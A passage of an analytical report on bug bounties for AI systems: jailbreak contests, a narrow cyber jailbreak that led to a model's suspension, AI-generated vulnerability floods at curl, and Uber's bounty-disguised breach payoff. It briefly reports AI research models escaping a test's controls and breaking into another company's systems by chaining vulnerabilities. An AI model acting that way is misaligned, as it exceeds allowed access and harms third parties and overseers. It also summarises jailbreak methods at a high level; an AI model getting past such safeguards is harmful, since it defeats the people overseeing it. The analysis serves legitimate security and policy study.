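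When nobody wins, the result puts a rough limit on how easily people like the participants can break the safeguard. If they find universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of r per hour, the chance that they find none in H hours is:

e^(−r × H).

Participants spent 1,736 hours on the Sonnet 4.5 system without finding a universal jailbreak. If they could find one every 580 hours on average, there would be a 5% chance of finding none in 1,736 hours. The test therefore gives reasonable evidence that a universal jailbreak takes people like these more than about 580 hours, or 14 weeks of full-time work. That would deter a curious amateur, but a determined group with four capable members could put in the same hours in a month.

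The calculation also assumes that attackers are no better than the participants. Participants made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage system that guarded Opus 4 without finding a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues note in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. If Anthropic had relied on the bounty alone, it would have overestimated the system's strength.

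A participant can also fail because of one question the model won't answer. In the 2024 program, only four reports included an answer to the hardest question, while more than 30 included an answer to the easiest. An attacker who already knew the answer to the hardest question would not have needed the model's help with it. When Anthropic published the results, Willison (2025) criticised it on this point, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

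Anthropic defends its criterion by arguing that an amateur trying to build a biological weapon would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months, and couldn't tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Such a person would need a method that works reliably on almost every question. This is plausible for an amateur, but a trained biologist stuck on one step might need only one answer. Anthropic accepts that its protection is weaker against threats that require little guidance.

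Paying for partial success partly solves this problem. Anthropic's payments for it in 2024 brought in the nine reports that answered more than six questions. In its first two programs, OpenAI offered $10,000 to a team that answered every question using several prompts. It dropped that prize for GPT-5.5 and made partial rewards discretionary, so a researcher whose jailbreak answers three of the five questions can't know whether it is worth reporting.

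### What a successful attack proves

A successful attack proves that a safeguard can be bypassed, but the answers it produces may be less useful to an attacker than the contest score implies. In the February 2025 contest, passing answers to seven of the eight questions scored between 59% and 75% of the unguarded model's average. On the other question, they scored slightly higher than the unguarded model. The jailbreaks therefore usually lost detail, though probably in part because participants could stop improving an answer as soon as it passed.

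Contest participants also get help that a real attacker wouldn't. They learned from an automatic grader whether each answer was good enough, and on one question every successful entrant needed at least 40 rounds of feedback. Without that feedback, someone trying to make a weapon would have to test the instructions in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the challenge, whereas in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them.

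Anthropic tested more directly whether a jailbreak would help an amateur. It gave 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience up to 16 hours to plan how to obtain an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a guarded model and a tool that applied a jailbreak written by an expert. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet-only group, even though it was given an extra day because of technical problems.

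The trial is useful evidence because it measured what people could do with the answers rather than how many facts the answers contained. But with eight people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warns against assuming that others would help as little.

### The narrow jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline

In June 2026, a jailbreak that would not have won any of these contests had far larger consequences than the winning jailbreaks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with new classifiers meant to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. SecurityWeek reported that an external bounty had run for more than 1,000 hours before the release and produced no universal jailbreak. Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning that Amazon researchers had got it to identify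 software flaws, which its safeguards should have prevented. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities quickly enough, so it suspended the model for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak was minor because less capable models could find the same flaws. Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and restored the model on 1 July. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often. These safeguards were already far more intrusive than the ones for weapons. At launch, up to 5% of sessions triggered a switch to a weaker model, according to SecurityWeek.

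The bounty was for a method that worked across many kinds of attack, while the Amazon report described one that worked on a narrow task, so the two results are compatible. But the government's response shows that developers can't judge safeguards only by whether anyone finds a universal jailbreak. Anthropic has since opened a HackerOne program that accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 even if they aren't universal.

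Anthropic has also drafted a scale that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero, and the other factors aren't considered. A method that found a famous software flaw in 2021, before anyone knew of it, would have rated highly then but would score zero today because ordinary scanners detect the flaw.

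A scale like this could let developers pay for narrow jailbreaks in proportion to the danger, as they already do for flaws in code. It would not settle who judges how much a jailbreak helps an attacker. After Fable 5's release, a researcher claimed to have broken its safeguards. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs came from other models and the rest contained only public information. If that is right, the claim should score zero, but Anthropic was judging an attack on its own product.

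## What outside researchers add when AI systems also find flaws

Outside researchers now use AI models to look for flaws and write reports, and developers use similar models to search their own products. AI makes reports easier to produce, but someone still has to check them, so a bounty costs more to run. As developers' own searches improve, outsiders have less to find. A public bounty is therefore harder to justify than it used to be, unless outsiders still find serious flaws that the developer's staff and models miss.

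### Programs that closed, split or cut their rewards

The best-documented case is curl, a free tool with billions of installations that transfers data over the internet. During 2025 the project received more and more AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, curl's founder, Stenberg (2026), analyzes one that named a function missing from the code and described a crash that never happened. According to the Russian-language news report *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026), the share of reports that curl confirmed as vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% to less than 5%. Reviewers went from reading about seven reports for each real vulnerability to reading more than 20.

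LWN lists several remedies that Stenberg tried. He asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports and left HackerOne. Even then, some AI-assisted reports had been useful. Tsai, in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, quotes a news article saying Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good ones.

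The junk then almost disappeared, but the number of reports kept growing. curl returned to HackerOne in March, and by April the volume had doubled again while the confirmed share had recovered to 15–16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*. By Stenberg's account, quoted in Willison (2026), reports in May were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate. The exhausted maintainers took no vulnerability reports in July. One week in October brought about ten new reports a day, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. In his slides, he says that assessing a report takes hours to days, and that better reports take longer. At three hours each, ten reports a day would take 30 hours of work.

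Since 26 October, curl has asked researchers to post low- and medium-severity flaws in public and to use HackerOne only for the rest. Stenberg accepts in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit minor flaws, but he hopes more people will share the work.

Ending payments may have deterred some junk reports, but better AI tools may explain most of the change. AI models improved in the same months, and Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, reports that every one of the hundreds of recent submissions involved AI. curl does not seem to have brought back its payments. The later flood shows that people will now send large numbers of accurate reports for free, at least to a famous project. That makes it harder to justify paying much for minor flaws in code.

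The Internet Bug Bounty for open-source software had stopped taking new reports by early May 2026 because of the volume of AI-assisted research. In July, the code-hosting firm GitHub split its bounty into a public program and a private one (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Neither appears to have reversed its change.

Google kept its bug bounty programs open but changed the rewards, and says it is giving priority to flaws that AI tools have more trouble finding. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that some Chrome rewards are a tenth of what they were, and that the base reward for a memory error in Chrome is now $500, with more for flaws that attackers can reach and exploit. A full chain of Chrome flaws still earns up to $250,000. For Android, Google raised its top reward from $1 million to $1.5 million, which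 goes to researchers who take over the security chip in a Pixel phone without the owner touching anything and keep control afterwards.

Google also now prefers short Chrome bug reports with a working demonstration, because its own tools can explain a bug and suggest a fix. *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Google expects to pay out more in total in 2026 than in 2025, even though it pays less for many individual reports. These changes still seem to be in force.

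A $500 reward can be reasonable if the search has become much quicker. By the break-even formula, someone who could earn $1,000 a day elsewhere needs a $4,000 reward to justify a two-day search with even odds of finding a flaw. If an AI tool cuts the search to a quarter of a day, $500 is enough. That reduction doesn't apply to the phone chip if AI tools are of little help with it.

### What AI finds in other people's software

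AI developers have published far more about flaws in other people's software than about flaws in their own. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered open-source projects access to its latest model through the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also searches widely used open-source software for flaws and publishes its progress on a dashboard.

The dashboard tracks each finding through several stages defined by Anthropic (2026). Claude produces candidates, outside security firms check them, and the projects' maintainers receive the ones that pass. The dashboard then counts how many the maintainers acknowledge and how many they patch. Its "true positive rate" includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix, so a high rate shows that Claude's findings are real but not that they are new or worth fixing. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic lowered three of its totals, including the number reported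 to maintainers, mainly because many findings turned out to duplicate its own earlier ones.

curl's maintainers published their verdict on one batch. On 5 November Anthropic's automated scanner sent them reports of 45 vulnerabilities, 44 of which it had rated as low severity. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the results:

| Maintainers' verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real vulnerability, all low severity | 5 | 11% |
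| Ordinary bug with no security effect | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The patch recommended in the incorrect report would have created the flaw the report described. Stenberg considers the reports good overall but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received turned out to be ordinary bugs. Part of the difference between that share and this batch's is that curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Two weeks after the batch arrived, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed.

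Flaws can remain after an AI search finds none. On 24 August 2026 Stenberg wrote that Anthropic's Mythos model and OpenAI's Codex Security found nothing more to report in curl. The security company Aisle then ran its own AI system on the same code and had sent in 29 reports by the next day. Six of its findings became CVE entries, according to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026).

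Fort works for Aisle, which gains from the comparison, but curl's maintainers support the main claim. Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credits the company with 35 published vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group or person, and attributes some of that success to its "skilled humans". This is good evidence that a second search with different tools and people can find what the first one missed. It is weaker evidence for bounties, because Aisle worked closely with the maintainers as a partner and curl had stopped paying rewards months before the August search.

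AI also seems to make rediscovery more common. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, that the firm Calif found with one of OpenAI's models. The security company Wiz found it independently. Models are particularly good at finding variants of known flaws, an ability Google has also noticed. Stenberg says that whenever curl publishes fixes, researchers feed them to their models to look for similar mistakes. A company can run the same search itself as soon as it receives a report, so it has less reason to pay outsiders for the variants.

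### What OpenAI finds in its own systems

OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes an internal sprint in which more than 250 people used the company's latest cybersecurity models to examine over 100 of its own service areas. They closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day. Some of those were probably already known, since the teams began by gathering existing findings into one list.

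The search also produced a lot of noise. OpenAI identified 37% of the findings as duplicates, and its agents reproduced only 19.5% of findings on a running copy of the software. The remaining findings weren't all false, because some tests failed when the copy lacked a component or had the wrong settings. After this check, the false-positive rate was 0.81%. OpenAI therefore had to build a filter for AI-generated reports, which a volunteer project like curl can't easily do, and it can use the same filter on reports from its bounty.

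The sprint's results don't show how many flaws remain or how serious the 53 issues were. OpenAI also found that some patches engineers had merged into the code had not reached every machine. OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, a French version of the same account, cautions that marking a finding complete does not prove that anyone has deployed the fix and independently verified it.

OpenAI has since brought in more outside firms. It announced its sprint with the security firm Cathedral on 2 November 2026, and four days later it said another firm, Hacktron, would test the connections between its systems and third-party services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have published results from either project.

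These projects suggest that OpenAI doesn't expect its own staff and models to find everything. But it invited both firms, and gave Cathedral's researchers its models to use. A hired team that can search much faster with AI may find many of the flaws that a bounty would otherwise have uncovered.

### Whether public bounties still earn their cost

On one reading of these changes, a public bounty is becoming an expensive way to sort through unhelpful reports. The developer has its own source code and can use new models before anyone else, so outsiders running publicly available models will often report flaws it already knows about. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Refocuses Cybersecurity Efforts on Patching Over Discovery* adds that OpenAI now considers getting patches deployed more pressing than finding flaws. If engineers already have more valid findings than they can fix, another minor report only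 adds to the backlog.

But a program that stops reading reports can miss a very serious one. In the autumn of 2026, during the flood, curl received a report of a high-severity flaw. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, says the project had published only two others that severe since 2021, and it brought its next release forward by several weeks to fix the flaw. A company could cut the volume by restricting who may report, but it would risk losing reports like this one.

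The other reading is that outsiders find different flaws from those AI systems find. In his slides, Stenberg describes AI as great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security context. That weakness should matter most for features that work as designed but can be misused. OpenAI seeks such problems through its safety bounty, which covers issues that "fall outside conventional security vulnerabilities", in a phrase Quinn quotes. Flaws can also arise where two companies' products interact. For example, outsiders found that other browser extensions could start tasks in Claude for Chrome, although nobody knows whether Anthropic's own tools would have found this flaw later.

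Outsiders may not keep their advantage in combining flaws across products. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* describes how, in July 2026, its research models escaped the controls on a test and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models used exposed passwords or keys and chained several vulnerabilities together. A developer could use the same ability to look for chains of flaws in its own products.

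OpenAI raised its bounty rewards on the same day it announced the Cathedral sprint. Pogorelec reports that the bounty complements the company's internal AI searches. OpenAI would have had little reason to raise the rewards if it thought outsiders had nothing left to find. But higher rewards cost less once an internal search has removed the easy flaws, because fewer people can claim them. OpenAI may therefore have raised its rewards because it expects to pay for fewer reports.

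A bounty's value depends partly on who gains the most speed from AI. In a simple model, attackers, the company and outside researchers each search for the same flaw at a steady rate, and the first to find it either exploits it or gets it fixed. The chance that attackers come first is:

a ÷ (a + c + r),

where a, c and r are the speeds of the attackers, the company and the researchers. If researchers search only when there is a bounty, r is zero without one. The speeds below are hypothetical.

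| Situation | Speeds (a, c, r) | Attackers first, no bounty | Attackers first, with bounty | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1, 5, 2 | 16.7% | 12.5% | 4.2 points |
| Everyone becomes 10 times faster | 10, 50, 20 | 16.7% | 12.5% | 4.2 points |
| Company becomes 20 times faster, others 10 | 10, 100, 20 | 9.1% | 7.7% | 1.4 points |
| Company becomes 5 times faster, others 10 | 10, 25, 20 | 28.6% | 18.2% | 10.4 points |

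If AI speeds everyone up equally, the bounty is worth as much as before. It loses about two-thirds of its value if the company gains twice as much speed as the others, and more than doubles in value if the company gains half as much.

Different rows probably apply to different flaws. The third row seems to fit memory errors and variants of known bugs best, because access to the code helps a lot in finding them. The fourth may apply to misuse of product features, if the company's models look mainly for mistakes in code while attackers experiment with the product. Similarly, Google now pays less for flaws that AI finds easily and more for those it doesn't. But most AI developers' public bounties still exclude much of the model behaviour that a search of the code is least likely to reveal.

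### What data would settle the question

The most useful figure would be the share of serious flaws that outsiders reported first. Developers would need to publish separate figures for staff, internal AI searches, hired testers and the bounty, and split each between code and model behaviour. Atefi and colleagues found that outsiders supplied 48% of valid reports for Chromium, but those reports predate current AI tools.

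OpenAI probably has most of the necessary records. Its process combines the AI's findings with existing vulnerability reports and merges duplicates. But the playbook's suggested measures of success, such as the quality of findings and the human effort required, don't include who found each flaw first. Labeling each finding with its source would take very little work.

Counting the flaws that outside researchers reported first would overstate what a bounty adds, because the developer might have found some of them a week later. The developer could check by running its internal search on the product as it stood just before each outside report. If bounty researchers were first to report 25 serious flaws in a year and the internal search found 15 of them, the bounty would have revealed ten flaws that the developer would otherwise have missed and given it earlier notice of the other 15. If rewards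 and staff time came to $600,000, the developer would have paid $24,000 for each serious flaw reported, but $60,000 for each one it would otherwise have missed. The rerun has to use the tools the developer had at the time, since a newer model may have been trained on a published report of the flaw.

Duplicates are useful here too. If two searches are independent and every flaw is equally easy to find, the overlap between them gives an estimate of the total:

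total flaws ≈ (found by the company × found by outsiders) ÷ found by both.

Outside researchers let a company estimate how many flaws its system has, which it can't do by searching alone. If the company finds 40 flaws, outsiders find 20, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 80. The two groups have found 50 different flaws between them, so about 30 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the easy ones, and running similar AI tools makes their lists overlap even more.

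Outsiders would also need a reason to believe the company's account of what it already knew. Anthropic already uses a method that could help. When it records a flaw in someone else's software, it publishes a hash on its dashboard, a string of characters computed from the flaw's details that doesn't reveal them. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had them on the earlier date. If Anthropic did the same for flaws in its own products, it could prove to a researcher that a report was a duplicate.

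## Confidentiality, legal protection and bounties used to hide a breach

Most bounties ask researchers to keep quiet about a flaw for a time, and many promise not to sue them. Both terms have good uses, but they also give a company some control over what customers, courts and regulators learn. Critics have therefore accused companies of using bounties to manage their legal liability, a more serious charge than seeking good publicity. The best-documented case is Uber's response to a 2016 data theft.

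### How Uber paid for silence

Uber had already lost data in 2014, when an intruder found a key to its cloud storage in code that an engineer had posted publicly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, then began investigating the company's security. In 2015 Uber hired Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor of computer crime, as its chief security officer. He helped prepare Uber's answers to the FTC and testified under oath in November 2016.

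Ten days after that testimony, a hacker emailed Uber and demanded a six-figure payment. According to the FTC, the intruders said they used passwords exposed in other companies' breaches to get into Uber's private code, where they found another storage key. They downloaded data on about 57 million riders and drivers, including roughly 600,000 driver's licence numbers. At least some of it was unencrypted, although Uber had told the FTC that it encrypted such data. Flynn (2018) told the US Senate in *Testimony of John Flynn* that Uber's engineers closed the entry point within 24 hours. Flynn had led the technical work, while Sullivan ran the overall response.

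Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through HackerOne, which hosted its bounty program, before it knew their real names. The program's nominal maximum was $10,000, and its rules did not authorise rewards for anyone who had taken users' personal data, according to the criminal complaint quoted in Simpluris' *Uber Former Exec Allegedly Attempted to Cover Up Data Breach*. In return, the hackers agreed to delete the data and signed a non-disclosure agreement that presented the theft as vulnerability research and falsely stated that they had not taken or stored any data. Prosecutors alleged that an employee questioned this statement and Sullivan insisted on keeping it (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Former Chief Security Officer For Uber Charged With Obstruction Of Justice*). After Uber identified the hackers, they signed new copies in their real names that still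 contained the false statement.

Sullivan told Travis Kalanick, the chief executive at the time, that the hackers had signed, but he kept the breach from Uber's general counsel and the FTC. He also approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's stored data was encrypted. In 2017 he told Kalanick's successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, that the hackers had not downloaded anything. Khosrowshahi found out the truth, fired him, and disclosed the breach that November, a year after Uber learned of it. In the meantime, the two hackers broke into other technology companies, which they might not have been able to do if Uber had gone to the police.

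In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, according to the same prosecutors' *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years' Probation*. Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023) also reports 200 hours of community service, and describes the case as probably the first criminal prosecution of a security executive for mishandling a breach.

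On appeal, Sullivan argued that the NDA had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in March 2025 and issued an amended ruling in November. In *USA v. Sullivan*, Judge McKeown (2025) explains that authorisation depends on whether someone has permission at the moment of access. Uber had given the hackers none, and their conduct "could not be laundered through an NDA". She adds that letting companies change permission retroactively would harm honest researchers, because a company could withdraw its approval after a legal test and make that test a crime. The Supreme Court declined to hear Sullivan's case on 29 June 2026 (*Order List*, 2026).

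### What the case proves about bounties

The case shows that a company can use a bounty to make a payoff look routine. Uber already had a way to pay hackers, a reason to call them researchers, and a customary expectation of confidentiality. The payment went through the platform even though it was ten times the program's stated maximum. Anyone who saw only the program's total spending would have had no reason to suspect a theft.

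But Sullivan had to break the program's rules to use it this way. The FTC called the payment "unlike a legitimate bug bounty" because it went to the people who had stolen the data. Flynn said the program had helped Uber resolve more than 800 flaws by February 2018 for about $1.3 million, or roughly $1,600 each. He was an Uber employee defending the company before Congress, so he had reason to stress its successes. Still, his figures suggest that a program that helped hide a crime can also find many real flaws.

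Sullivan's crimes were obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony, and he could have committed both without a bounty. The courts did not rule against large rewards or NDAs in general.

Nobody knows how often companies have done something similar, because a successful cover-up stays hidden. Uber's became public only after a change of management. VonCannon, a lawyer quoted in Daily Journal's *9th Circuit panel skeptical of appeal by ex-Uber security chief and attorney*, thinks companies are now very unlikely to repeat it, because security chiefs know that prosecutors could charge them personally. That seems right for a theft on this scale, but the conviction does little to discourage a company from keeping secret an honest researcher's report of an embarrassing flaw.

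### Whether a bounty reduces liability

A company might hope for legal benefits from a bounty. If it authorises testing in advance, it can argue that a researcher who glimpses customer data has not caused a reportable breach. Confidentiality delays customers and their lawyers from learning about a flaw. After an attack, the company can cite the bounty as evidence that it took reasonable care.

These benefits are limited. The privacy group EPIC told Congress in 2018 that bounties "do not excuse non-compliance with data breach notification laws" (*FTC Stregnthens Penalties Against Uber for Covering Up Data Breach*, 2018). The FTC also withdrew its first settlement with Uber and proposed a broader one that covered how the company responds to outside reports and required it to keep records on its bounty program. A bounty can therefore give a regulator more to inspect after a scandal.

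Reports can also increase a company's liability. Each valid report is dated evidence that the company knew about a flaw. If an attacker later exploits the flaw, a customer's lawyer can ask a court to order the company to hand over the report, and an NDA with the researcher won't normally prevent that. Anthropic requires researchers to tell the company about any data they see by accident, which gives it a written record of the exposure. A company that cared only about its legal position might prefer not to invite reports.

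AI developers have simpler ways to limit their liability to customers than running a bounty. Johnson (2026), in *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, points out that Anthropic's terms disclaim all warranties, including those about accuracy, reliability and security. Those terms would apply whether or not Anthropic ran a bounty. Liability therefore seems to explain the secrecy rules in bounties better than it explains the decision to run one.

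### When researchers may publish

Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. However, its rules require researchers to wait for written confirmation before publishing and set no deadline for Anthropic to give it, so a researcher who follows the rules can never publish if Anthropic never replies. The unpaid program that Anthropic closed in May 2026 had promised to "collaborate expeditiously" on timely disclosure (Anthropic, 2026). The bounty rules that replaced it omit this promise, though they refer researchers to HackerOne's disclosure guidelines.

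Researchers who publish early may also lose their legal protection. Anthropic promises not to sue people who follow its policy in good faith, but it makes the "sole determination" of whether they have. Most researchers will probably never dispute that decision, but those who do will tend to be the ones who disagree with Anthropic about a serious flaw, and they need the protection most.

Publication can lead a developer to correct its mistakes. Anthropic wrongly closed the October 2025 report about Claude leaking user data, then reversed its decision after the researcher published. Anthropic might have noticed the error anyway, but a researcher who had waited for written confirmation would have had less leverage.

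Google and Microsoft also ask researchers to coordinate publication with them. In recent cases, Aim Security published the EchoLeak flaw after Microsoft had fixed it, but the invisible-text flaw in Gemini became public after Google had declined to fix it. A developer that decides not to fix a flaw has a weak case for asking researchers to stay silent, because users can protect themselves only if they know about the problem.

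Many companies give researchers no guidance about publication. Piao and colleagues found disclosure guidelines in 56% of the policies that mention AI and 50% of the others. Without guidelines, researchers have to negotiate with the company or guess what they may publish.

OpenAI agrees on a publication date with researchers in its security bounty, but its biology program, which pays for universal jailbreaks, is much stricter about disclosure. The April 2026 terms put "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under an NDA (OpenAI), and the permanent program that followed in July also requires an NDA (OpenAI). Because the April terms cover communications, a participant who thinks OpenAI wrongly rejected a jailbreak apparently can't publish the exchange, even with the dangerous parts removed.

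### What secrecy protects and what it costs

There are strong reasons to keep the jailbreaks themselves secret. Anyone can copy a published prompt in seconds, but a developer may need days or months to strengthen its safeguards. A prompt that no longer works on one model may still work on another. Publishing the model's answers is worse, because instructions for making a weapon remain dangerous after the developer has fixed the safeguard.

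These reasons don't apply equally to everything that a participant or developer could reveal about a test.

| Information | Value to an attacker | Value to outsiders judging the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The exact prompt | High, at least until the developer fixes the weakness | Moderate, mainly to experts |
| The model's dangerous answers | High, even after a fix | Moderate, mainly to experts |
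| A general description of the method | Moderate | Moderate |
| Number of participants and hours worked | Almost none | High |
| Whether anyone succeeded | Low | High |
| Time taken to fix a weakness | Low, once the fix is complete | High |
| Reasons for rejecting a claim | Low, if the dangerous details are removed | High |

Anthropic has published much of the information in the lower rows for several of its tests. OpenAI could do the same, since an NDA that silences participants doesn't normally stop the company from releasing its own totals. An attacker would learn little from those totals beyond whether other people had succeeded. OpenAI's silence about results is therefore harder to defend than its ban on publishing prompts.

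Withholding the totals also removes a check on the developer. If OpenAI announced that nobody had won, outsiders would have to trust its count, its marking of the answers and its choice of questions. A participant who knew the announcement was misleading would breach the agreement by publicly contradicting it. An independent expert bound by a similar agreement could check the disputed cases without making the jailbreaks public, but OpenAI's published terms do not provide for one.

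Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* shows that an evaluator can keep dangerous details from the public without giving up control over publication. Transluce, which tests AI systems, gives developers advance notice of serious security vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks and severe weaknesses related to biological or offensive cyber capabilities. It puts most other problems with model behaviour in a separate category. Transluce keeps its freedom to publish, partly so that developers have a reason to fix what it finds. It can set these terms for its own research, but anyone who wants OpenAI's $50,000 prize must accept OpenAI's terms.

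### Legal protection for people who test models

Testing a product without an invitation can be legally risky. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that it would no longer charge people for good-faith security research. But HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told Johnson that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". For example, someone who checks whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice may not be looking for a security flaw in the usual sense.

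Safe harbour promises are meant to reduce this risk. The legal scholar Amit Elazari studied the contracts behind ordinary bounties in the late 2010s and found that many offered poor protection. A company could invite people to test its product while its terms of use prohibited what the testing required. Elazari campaigned for standard wording that would clearly authorise the research.

Model testing raises the same conflict. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that the terms AI companies use to deter misuse also discourage good-faith safety research. None of the seven leading developers examined in the paper offered comprehensive protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour (Stanford HAI).

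Other threats may matter more in practice than a lawsuit. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a talk about the paper, Longpre said that researchers fear losing their accounts, which had already happened at many companies, and hurting their chances of a job there. A developer can close an account in minutes without going to court, and the researcher may then be unable to finish the study or check a fix.

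Anthropic's current promise doesn't solve this problem. Its bounty rules promise no legal action but don't mention keeping a researcher's account open. They protect research that follows the bounty's policy, which places jailbreaks out of scope. The text therefore doesn't clearly protect someone who emails Anthropic a jailbreak as it asks, though it would be strange for the company to sue them. The rules also require researchers to obey "all applicable" laws, which is little help to someone who is unsure whether a test is legal.

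GitHub offers researchers more protection. It promises not to pursue civil or criminal action, or notify the police, over accidental or good-faith violations of its bounty policy. It also grants a limited exemption from its site rules. It shares even anonymous details of a report with an affected company only after that company commits not to take legal action against the researcher. Anthropic protects researchers' names and contact details, but reserves the right to share report data with third parties as needed and doesn't promise to get such a commitment first.

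*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a follow-up paper by 34 authors in March 2025, proposed wider changes, which Longpre and Appel (2025) summarise in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. The proposals include legal wording for developers to adopt, a design for bounties that cover AI flaws beyond security, a standard report form, and a central body to send each report to every affected company. At present, many researchers tell nobody about a flaw or tell only one developer, even when it affects several. A central body would help with this, but each developer would still have to agree not to punish the person who found the flaw.

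### Who has adopted protection for AI research

HackerOne (2026) released a standard AI research safe harbour on 20 January 2026. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorised research. This directly addresses the conflict that Elazari and Longpre et al. identified.

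The protection covers only AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so a researcher testing a product built on another company's model may have permission from only one of the two companies. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* also explains that adopting the protection doesn't change which products a program covers. A company could display the badge and still refuse to pay for jailbreaks.

HackerOne's announcement of its AI safe harbour didn't name any company that had adopted it. The announcement listed Anthropic as a customer of the platform, but that doesn't mean Anthropic has accepted the safe harbour's terms. The program data for Anthropic's bounty from May 2026 has blank fields for both the AI safe harbour and the older Gold Standard Safe Harbor, which covers ordinary security research. The unpaid program that Anthropic had just closed included the older one. A blank field doesn't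 prove that a company has declined, but researchers can't rely on protection that the company hasn't clearly offered.

Uptake of the older standard suggests that the new one may spread slowly. HackerOne introduced the older standard in 2022 and calls it widely adopted, but pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found it in 171 of the 590 programs visible to one researcher's account, or 29%. This figure is only a rough guide because pwnkit has not released the underlying data and other accounts may see different programs.

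Across the wider industry, Piao and colleagues found some form of safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of those that don't. The higher figure covers only 48 vendors. Together, the two percentages imply that about 54 of the study's 168 policies have a safe harbour, which is roughly one in five of its 264 vendors. These figures include any safe harbour clause, whether it is as detailed as GitHub's or much narrower.

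A company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors. In the Uber case, McKeown expressly left open whether a bounty can give researchers advance authorisation under the hacking law. Legislators haven't resolved this either. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten state bills on advanced AI and found no safe harbour for security research done with AI's help. The Michigan bill would have large developers treat a cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model" as a critical risk. Although it doesn't regulate researchers, a cautious developer might respond by blocking anyone whose requests look like an attack, including people preparing a bounty report.

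## How to tell substantive outside checks from symbolic ones

Other industries have used outside checks for much longer than AI developers have. Two studies of industrial pollution, one in the United States and one in India, tested whether such checks changed what companies did.

### A chemical industry program without penalties

The main trade association of the US chemical industry created Responsible Care in October 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Every member of the association had to adopt the program's ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but did not specify by how much. Members assessed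 their own progress each year and did not need an outsider to check it. The association never expelled anyone for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the Responsible Care program with other chemical companies, using the emissions reports that US factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

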